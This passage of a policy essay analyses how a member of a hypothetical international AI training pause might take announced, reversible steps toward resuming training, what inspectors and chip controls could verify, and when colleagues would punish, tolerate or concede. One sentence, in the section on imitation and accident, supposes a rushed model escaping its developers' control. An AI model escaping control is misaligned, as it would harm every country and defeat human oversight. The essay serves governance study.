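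The essay argues that AI progress speeds itself up because each model helps researchers build the next, whereas having 25 pounds of enriched uranium doesn't help enrich another 25. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since enrichment also gets faster as it approaches weapons-grade. The more important difference is that analysts could calculate this acceleration in advance for uranium, but would have to estimate it for AI while it was happening.

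### What a member could undo

A member could offer to delete the model it had trained. In one way this would be a sacrifice, much as diluting uranium would have been for Iran, because the member would have to repeat the whole run to get the model back. For the largest run in the example, that would take another 145 days on 100,000 chips.

Unlike uranium, which inspectors can weigh and nobody can copy, a model's weights are a file that can be copied. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Inspectors could watch the member delete one copy without learning whether others existed. If someone had stolen the file, even an honest member could not undo the step.

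The model may also have passed on some of its abilities before its deletion. Developers can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation, and *AI breakout time* describes this as a quick and cheap way to come within one or two generations of the frontier. If the member had let its own researchers use the model for a few months, their results would also remain. Deletion therefore undoes more if it comes soon after training and few people have used the model.

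Research findings are the hardest part of a resumption to reverse. A failed experiment can be as useful as a successful one, because the staff learn what not to try again. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Their draft provides for interviews with researchers and checks on where they work. These measures could show that a researcher had stopped working on a forbidden method, but the researcher would still know the method.

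*The Closing Window* (2026) rates how hard it would be to reverse developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. It rates the release of autonomous AI models and new ways of building AI as "almost impossible" to reverse, and training spread over many separate sites as difficult to reverse. These ratings are judgements, but they suggest which steps a dissenter should avoid if it wants others to believe its offer to reverse course. It could undo very little after publicly releasing a model or developing a new training method.

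Reopening a site would be easier to undo. The member could switch the chips off or return them to inference, and inspectors could check that they stayed that way. Larger training runs fall in between. The member can stop them, but others would have to trust its word about copies of the trained models and accept that its staff would keep the experience they had gained.

### What inspectors could confirm

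A declared run is the easiest kind to verify, because the member wants others to measure it. If inspectors know how many chips a site has and how long they ran, they can calculate the most compute the run could have used. For example, 10,000 H100s running nonstop at their top 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second each could do at most about 2.6×10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so the member could not have hidden a run of 5×10^26 FLOP on them in that time.

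Inspectors could learn much more about a forbidden run if the dissenter offered them the access that MIRI's draft requires for permitted runs. Under the draft, a member must submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and must provide intermediate versions of the model on request. With this access, inspectors could confirm which methods the dissenter was using and test the model as it improved, though they might still miss some of its abilities.

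It would be much harder to confirm that the member was doing nothing else. According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. *Is a pause enforceable* raises the possibility that every pause has a size below which training runs are too small to police. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that smaller thresholds make it easier to acquire enough chips outside an agreement, but it does not identify a size at which controls on such purchases fail.

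Forbidden research is even harder to detect, because it may need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out that a state is developing better algorithms in a secret data centre and using them there. Existing AI models could also do some of the research. Inspectors could screen the work these models do, but would be highly confident in the result only if the screening covered virtually all the relevant chips.

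A dissenter could prove most of what it needed to about a declared run by having people on site. Remote monitoring is less ready. Scher and colleagues say current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass the monitoring, and they expect secure mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop.

Some proposals would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody could link enough of them for a large training run. Chips with such limits do not yet exist, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Their value is also in doubt, because startups have already pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, but the methods are improving rapidly.

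### A pause that removes the chips

Almost every step in resuming training requires chips that can train models. Scher and colleagues considered having members destroy these chips, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding its infrastructure. They decided that the longer breakout time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI. Their draft therefore leaves a dissenter with the equipment for every step, whereas a completed hardwired pause would remove most of it.

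| Step | Chips stay under monitoring | Inference-only chips have replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs | Possible within days | Not practical without new or hidden chips |
| More total compute | Possible | Not practical without new or hidden chips |
| Reinforcement learning on existing models | Possible within hours | Not practical at scale |
| Research on algorithms | Possible | Possible in theory and in small experiments |
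| Reopened site | Possible | The site would have no suitable chips |
| No limit on compute | A credible warning | Mostly words |

To regain the missing steps, the member would have to make new training chips. This would require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that only three firms make the fast memory these chips require, and that nobody today could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Iran could restart its centrifuges at Fordow by connecting a cylinder of uranium, whereas a state under a hardwired pause would have to begin with an industrial project that took years and relied on suppliers in other countries, some of them probably fellow members.

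States could not reach this position quickly. Chips with a model built into them already exist, but they have had limited appeal because developers often replace their models. Until factories produced enough of these chips, the old ones would remain in use and a state could still take every step toward resuming training. The three Berkeley researchers also warn that a pause might not last unless states first make a sufficiently complete count of their existing training chips.

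The transition would also give a dissenting member a new step to take. The member could announce that it was withholding the next batch of chips it was due to give up, let inspectors count them, and promise to deliver them if the others reopened the question of the pause. This might be the most reversible step, because chips that stay switched off produce no models or new knowledge. But it would be available only while the member still had chips to withhold, so a member with doubts would have reason to act early. The proposal also allows for internationally governed research sites where training chips could remain in use. A state might be able to take over such a site on its territory and use it as Iran used Fordow.

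Members could also leave the chips in place but require one another's consent to use them. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would stop new chips from working unless several members kept renewing their licences. If one member broke the pause, the others could decline to renew, and it could then train only until its current licences expired. The length of a licence would therefore limit the size of its step. With 10,000 chips and 30-day licences, it could do at most about 10^25 FLOP under the assumptions used here.

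## Whether such steps would make colleagues end a pause

A dissenting member with chips and a current licence could take at least a few steps towards resuming training. These steps would help that member only if the others responded by ending the pause. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of this tactic, an announced and reversible breach of an AI agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies governments that break a pause in secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that notice a rival's breach only after a delay. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the response to violations among its open questions. Applying this work to announced steps therefore requires inference.

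A dissenter that expects the tactic to work has to believe five things:

1. It can take steps small enough that its colleagues will not expel it, but large enough to matter to them.
2. Its colleagues can see each step and trust that nothing more is happening.
3. Living with a partial resumption would be worse for them than ending the pause.
4. Punishing the member would also be worse for them than ending the pause.
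5. The member can bear the penalties and the danger of its own training.

### A demand that colleagues could grant

Iran gave its deadlines to governments that could not lift American sanctions. The members of a joint AI project could end their pause by a vote, so the main reason Iran's first steps failed would not apply. They could also grant part of the demand. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes how a limit on training compute could end through members raising it gradually. A dissenter could therefore ask for one higher limit instead of a complete end to the pause.

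The number of colleagues a dissenting member had to persuade would depend on the voting rule. If the project had ten members and needed three-quarters of them to end the pause, the dissenter would have to persuade seven others, so three frightened members could keep the pause in force. Under MIRI's draft, if the United States or China dissented, it would at first have to persuade only the other.

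Unlike Iran, however, the dissenter would have no restraint to offer in return once the pause ended. It could only offer to resume training together with its colleagues instead of alone. That has some value to the colleagues, because they would not fall behind. The dissenter could also accept common safety tests and continued inspections. But the colleagues would still face most of the danger that made them agree to a pause.

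Members that ended a pause might find it hard to stop a second time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes an analysis of competing firms in which each would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first is gambling that the other will follow. A dissenter could promise to rejoin a pause if joint training went badly, but all the members would then face the problem of who stops first again.

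### Steps that matter without causing expulsion

Colleagues would have good reason not to expel a large member. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. A pause without the United States would cover only about a quarter of that capacity. Expulsion might also end inspectors' access to the member's data centres, and the others would know less about its training.

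A member with a small share could still do enough training to worry the others. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million. If each country's share of these chips matched its share of computing capacity, the EU would have about a million. A tenth of those could complete a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit in MIRI's draft, in roughly five months. But colleagues could expel or punish a small member with much less harm to themselves than a large one.

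The size of the steps is a harder problem. Under a limit as low as MIRI's, the first steps would be almost harmless, so colleagues could tolerate them but would feel little pressure to end the pause. If the member started just above the limit and doubled the size of its training run at each step, it would need nine doublings to reach 500 times the limit, which would take about 18 months at Iran's pace of one step every 60 days. Larger steps would be faster, but they would look less like warnings and more like an attempt to race ahead.

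If the limit were near the frontier, even the dissenter's first run above it could matter to the other members, but it would also give them the strongest reason to expel the dissenter. Under a lower limit, the early steps would be safer but would put less pressure on the others. The dissenter needs to apply enough pressure without getting expelled, but it cannot know in advance how capable a model each step will produce.

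### What colleagues could see and what they would have to trust

A member that secretly breaches an agreement gains a lead that lasts after the others discover the breach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that have agreed to advance at a speed g, where full speed is 1. If one firm accelerates to full speed and its rival notices only after a delay L, the first firm gains a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival then goes to full speed immediately. With an agreed speed of one half and a delay of six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. In a complete pause, where the agreed speed is zero, the same delay gives a lead of six months.

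If a member announces a training run that breaks the pause, its colleagues learn of it almost immediately. Inspectors could also confirm an upper limit on the compute used at the declared site. The member would gain a lead only if its colleagues saw the step and decided not to match it. This is the best reason to announce a breach if the member wants the others to bargain instead of racing.

Colleagues would find it much harder to trust that nothing else was happening. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that owned them, but identified facilities housing only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so governments could probably do better. Still, a hidden training run using 100,000 chips across many small sites would need only about 2% of the 4.5 million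 chips that Epoch did not trace to an owner.

The announcement is some evidence that the member is honest, since a cheat would normally stay quiet. But a declared run could also help hide a secret one, by giving the member an innocent reason to keep its training staff together, buy data and fix its training code. The colleagues would have to judge how likely a secret run was, and inspectors at the declared site could not settle the question.

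More inspection might not be enough if the colleagues already distrusted the member. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms developing a dangerous technology and finds that, if they doubt their rivals' rationality, they may race to disaster in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which no firm would gain by changing only its own behaviour. A member with a long record of honest declarations might persuade its colleagues that its breach was limited, but one that had recently obstructed inspectors probably could not.

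### Whether ending the pause would be the cheapest answer

The colleagues can end the pause, tolerate the member's steps or punish it. A small model with invented numbers shows when they would choose each. It measures every cost from the colleagues' point of view:

- Ending the pause costs D, the danger they expect from a full resumption.
- Tolerating the steps costs rD + a. Here r is the share of the danger that the steps already create, and a is the advantage the colleagues lose to the dissenter.
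- Punishing costs K + (1 − q)(rD + a). K is the cost of applying the penalty, and q is the chance that it restores the pause. If it fails, the colleagues have paid for the penalty and must also live with the steps.

Suppose r is 0.3, a is 40, K is 20 and q is 0.6. The table compares colleagues who think training is very dangerous with those who think it is moderately dangerous.

| Response | Very dangerous (D = 100) | Moderately dangerous (D = 30) |
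|---|---|---|
| End the pause | 100 | 30 |
| Tolerate the steps | 30 + 40 = 70 | 9 + 40 = 49 |
| Punish the member | 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 48 | 20 + 0.4 × 49 = 39.6 |
| Cheapest response | Punish | End the pause |

Both groups would rather end the pause than tolerate the steps if D were low enough, but D is too high for the first group, which finds ending the pause the worst of the three responses. With these numbers, colleagues end the pause only if D is below about 41. The tactic therefore works best on colleagues who think training is only moderately dangerous. If they thought it almost harmless, the dissenter could probably persuade them in a meeting without needing to break the limit.

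This is a problem for the dissenter, because governments that join a pause would probably fear training. Finke assumes they would consider the risk comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. If so, the tactic would probably fail in the early years. It would be more likely to work after safety research had reduced the members' fears, but by then ordinary persuasion would be more likely to work too.

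Gan's game gives some independent support for this lesson. In it, a government that discovers a rival's breach can restart its own programme or keep waiting. If unrestrained development has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe, the leading country at first prefers to wait, because a race would be too dangerous. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. If the chance is 25%, it would restart from the first day. Gan treats the restart as a punishment that discourages cheating, but the dissenter wants a restart, and a less frightened government is readier to provide it.

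Whether colleagues would end the pause also depends on the size of the steps. In the next table, K and q stay the same, but the danger and advantage that the steps create vary.

| Steps taken so far | Cheapest response if D = 100 | Cheapest response if D = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (r = 0.02, a = 3) | Tolerate, at a cost of 5 | Tolerate, at a cost of 3.6 |
| Medium (r = 0.1, a = 15) | Tolerate, at a cost of 25 | Tolerate, at a cost of 18 |
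| Large (r = 0.3, a = 40) | Punish, at a cost of 48 | End the pause, at a cost of 30 |

A penalty is worth applying only if K is less than q(rD + a), which here means that the steps must harm the colleagues by more than about 33. Until then both groups wait, so the dissenter cannot tell whether its next large step will bring a concession or a penalty. It might continue because its colleagues tolerated the first steps, and then find that they were much more frightened than they had seemed.

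A smaller demand could succeed with frightened colleagues. In the first table, their best response to the large steps is to punish them, which leaves the colleagues with a loss of 48. They would be better off accepting a higher limit if they thought its danger was less than 48, with the full danger counted as 100. But they would lose much more by conceding if the dissenter demanded another increase a few months later.

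### What the model leaves out

D is fixed in the model, but it would change during a pause. In Gan's more dangerous scenario, two countries that race have an 80% chance of catastrophe. If they first pause together and continue safety research, the chance falls to 27% with a pause of 12 months, 7% with 24 months, 2.3% with 36 months and 1.5% with 48 months. Each extra year protects them less than the one before, so colleagues would lose little by ending the pause after three years. These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced level of AI in the model also ends the danger from the other country's programme. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% after a 24-month pause.

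A pause could also become more dangerous to end if members keep installing chips while they wait, because they can then train much faster once the limit disappears. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that unused compute could produce very rapid progress after an agreement ends. A dissenter could argue from this for raising the limit soon, before more chips accumulate. Its colleagues could conclude instead that they should stop installing chips.

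The model also treats the colleagues as one decision-maker. Some might want to punish the dissenter while others voted to end the pause, and they might do neither in time. They might also overestimate the danger of the declared run because they suspected a hidden one. The model counts removing the dissenter's advantage as the only benefit of ending the pause, although some members would also want the medicines or economic growth they expected from better AI. Including those benefits would make the tactic look stronger. The model also leaves out the example that a concession would set for other members, which would make the tactic look weaker if it were included.

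### Penalties and danger for the dissenter

Iran risked fairly little with its first steps because the most damaging American sanctions were already in force. A member in good standing of a joint AI project would have much more to lose. Its colleagues could stop selling it chips and the equipment to make them, exclude it from shared research, or restrict its trade. The Berkeley researchers who propose a hardwired pause write in Mint that states considering a breach should see themselves as players in a repeated game, in which future losses may far exceed the immediate gain. This applies even to a successful breach, since the member would need its colleagues' cooperation again after the pause.

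A small member has another reason to hesitate, because ending the pause would let everyone resume training, including a country with 15 times its computing capacity. The EU might have more influence over AI during a pause than in the race that followed. A small member would gain from ending the pause mainly if it expected to share in whatever the leaders built.

Gan describes two dangers from training. A capable model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. A run below the frontier adds little of either danger. A run that produces the world's most capable model adds the second immediately, and deleting the model afterwards can end only the first. A dissenter that escalated until it frightened its colleagues would also expose its own population to that second danger.

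The dissenter may simply think the danger is small, which would also make it hard to deter. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model an agreement between two rival blocs that can keep to it or restart a race. They assume that each bloc values winning the race about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and that breaking the agreement first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning. Under these assumptions, even a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe could persuade both to keep the agreement. A government that believed its researchers had solved the safety problem might put the chance far below 10%.

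Gan likewise assumes that every party prefers a joint pause to a race. In the main example, the joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and the race only 1, so the prospect of a race discourages a breach. It would not discourage a member that valued the race more than the pause, so colleagues would have to threaten that member with something it disliked, such as losing its supply of chips.

### Steps as a warning that keeps a dissenter inside

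A member might consider these steps because leaving the agreement or cheating on it would be worse. Leaving would end inspectors' access and give its colleagues little time to respond. If it cheated, they might learn of its training only when it had a decisive lead. By announcing a training run, it would show how strongly it objected while still bound by most of the rules, and its colleagues could measure the run while they negotiated.

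A member's words alone might not convince its colleagues that it is close to leaving, because any member can say so and they cannot tell whether it is bluffing. A member that accepts penalties for a training run of little practical value has shown that it cares whether the pause continues. Even if the others refuse its demand, they can use this information to prepare for its departure or offer a smaller change.

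The steps might also help end a pause that was no longer needed. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions in their draft, including a years-long record of success in AI alignment and strong controls on misuse, but leave the details open. Members could therefore disagree in good faith about whether they had met the conditions. Some might also keep voting for the pause after the danger had passed because they profited from it, for example by owning the best existing models. According to Finke, members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own affairs. A limited breach could force a neglected review onto the agenda, as the French and German deficits did in the EU.

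The argument is strongest when the dissenter would really leave otherwise, the run poses almost no danger, and the members have no scheduled chance to reconsider. It is much weaker if the dissenter has merely lost a fair vote, because a member that broke the limit after every lost vote would be claiming a right to overrule the others.

### Imitation, accident and force

The 2015 nuclear deal limited only Iran's programme, so no other party could answer Iran's extra uranium by exceeding its own limit. A pause on AI training would limit every member, so each could answer another's forbidden training run with one of its own, and might feel safer doing so than waiting for a penalty to work. Aarne and Petrie expect that members of an agreement based on verification would probably respond to a breach by no longer complying or allowing verification themselves.

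Imitation could make small steps add up quickly. If two members took turns doubling the size of each other's last training run, the tenth doubling would produce a run more than 1,000 times the original limit, although each member had moved only five times. Neither would have chosen a run of that size at the start, and each could describe its latest step as a response to the other's.

This would end the pause without a vote. The dissenter would be free to train, as it wanted, but without the common safety tests or inspections that a joint resumption might have included. AI companies already describe a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported growing agreement in the industry that AI development might need to slow down, but also a belief that no lab could risk slowing down alone. A pause is meant to solve this problem,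 but one visible breach could bring it back.

The prospect that others will copy it may also discourage a member from taking the first step. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can keep to a slower pace partly because each expects that breaking the agreement would lead its rival to race. But this deters only a member that fears the race. A member that wants training to resume may welcome imitators, and colleagues who follow it would be granting its demand and getting nothing in return.

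If several members trained in a hurry, each would have an incentive to shorten its safety tests, making an accident more likely. A model that escaped its developers' control could harm all of them. The dissenter could promise to stop its own next run, but it could not stop a run it had provoked in another country.

Some colleagues might use force, which MIRI's draft allows in some cases. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that is militarily powerful but falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage while it still has one. A rival's announced training run could create that pressure even if the rival had promised to stop.

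The pressure would probably grow during the pause, and a step that colleagues could safely tolerate in the first year might look like an emergency in the third. In Gan's main example, a follower that began training secretly at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If it began two years later, after its computing capacity had grown, it would need less than six. If the follower announced its breach, the leader would lose no time discovering it, but would still have less time for talks and milder penalties than at the start of the pause.

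### Responses open to colleagues

Colleagues would be in a weak position, as the E3 were with snapback, if their only penalty was to expel the member or abandon the agreement. In the model, it makes no sense for colleagues to impose a penalty that loses them 20 in response to steps that lose them 5. But suppose they had a penalty that lost them 1 and had a 30% chance of ending the steps. Their expected loss from using it would be 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.5, slightly less than from tolerating the steps. They could therefore respond from the first step instead of waiting until the steps were dangerous.

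One such penalty would be to withhold as many new chips as the member had used in its forbidden run, and to deliver them once it stopped. Inspectors could count both sets of chips, and the colleagues could reverse the penalty as easily as the member could switch off its chips. They should be more careful about withholding safety research, because a member that kept training without it would endanger them as well. Any penalty would also have to increase if the member continued, because a rich government might accept a fixed penalty and keep training.

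Members could agree on these penalties before anyone broke a limit, and have them apply automatically unless a majority voted to suspend them. A member that broke a limit would then need a majority on its side to avoid a penalty. The penalties might end a dispute with a small member at once, but they would be less effective against the United States or China, which could obtain many chips without the others' help or retaliate with their own restrictions.

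Regular votes would give members less reason to break the limit, because they would know when they could next challenge it. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions by the end of that term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Members could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

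Five years may be too long for a member that changes its mind after one. Gan's main example also suggests a shorter term, because members need more and more monitoring to discourage secret training as computing capacity grows. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, this would happen after almost 32 months. The exact dates depend on invented values, but they suggest that members would do better to review the agreement every year or two than to fix its terms for five.

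A vote also creates opportunities for pressure. Finke notes that developers who expected the limit to expire could use the remaining time to prepare for faster training, and that interest groups could time their efforts to influence governments around the date. It also matters what happens by default, as it did for whaling and EU deficits. A pause that lapsed by default would favour the dissenter, but if the pause continued by default, the dissenter might see the vote as meaningless and go back to breaking the agreement in steps. Members could reduce both problems by voting on several possible limits instead of only on whether to keep the pause.

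Joint custody of chips would make such steps harder to take. Aarne and Petrie describe chips with a built-in security processor that enforces agreed rules, such as a maximum size for a training run. The processor would accept new rules only if all the members, or a large share of them, had signed them electronically. A dissenter could not exceed the limit even slightly without the others' signatures. It could still build chips without the processor, but this would take time and its colleagues might notice.

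*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that a system for withholding licences from chips in unauthorised places still needs technical research. It also calls the system politically speculative, because governments would see it as a threat to their sovereignty. They would have to accept that foreign governments could disable some of their most valuable equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips could always permit certain work, such as running models the members had already approved. Colleagues could then block a member's training without shutting down services that its hospitals or companies use.

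Shared control could also give the dissenter new leverage. If every rule change needed its signature, it could refuse to sign changes the others wanted until they raised the limit. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which one state secretly finds a way around the rules and then blocks the update that would fix the flaw, leaving it the only member free to train. They conclude that an agreement based on verification alone might be more stable, because the other members could respond to a breach immediately instead of first having to free their own chips. Requiring a large majority of signatures instead of all of them would weaken the dissenter's veto, but each member would then have to accept rules for its own chips that it had voted against.
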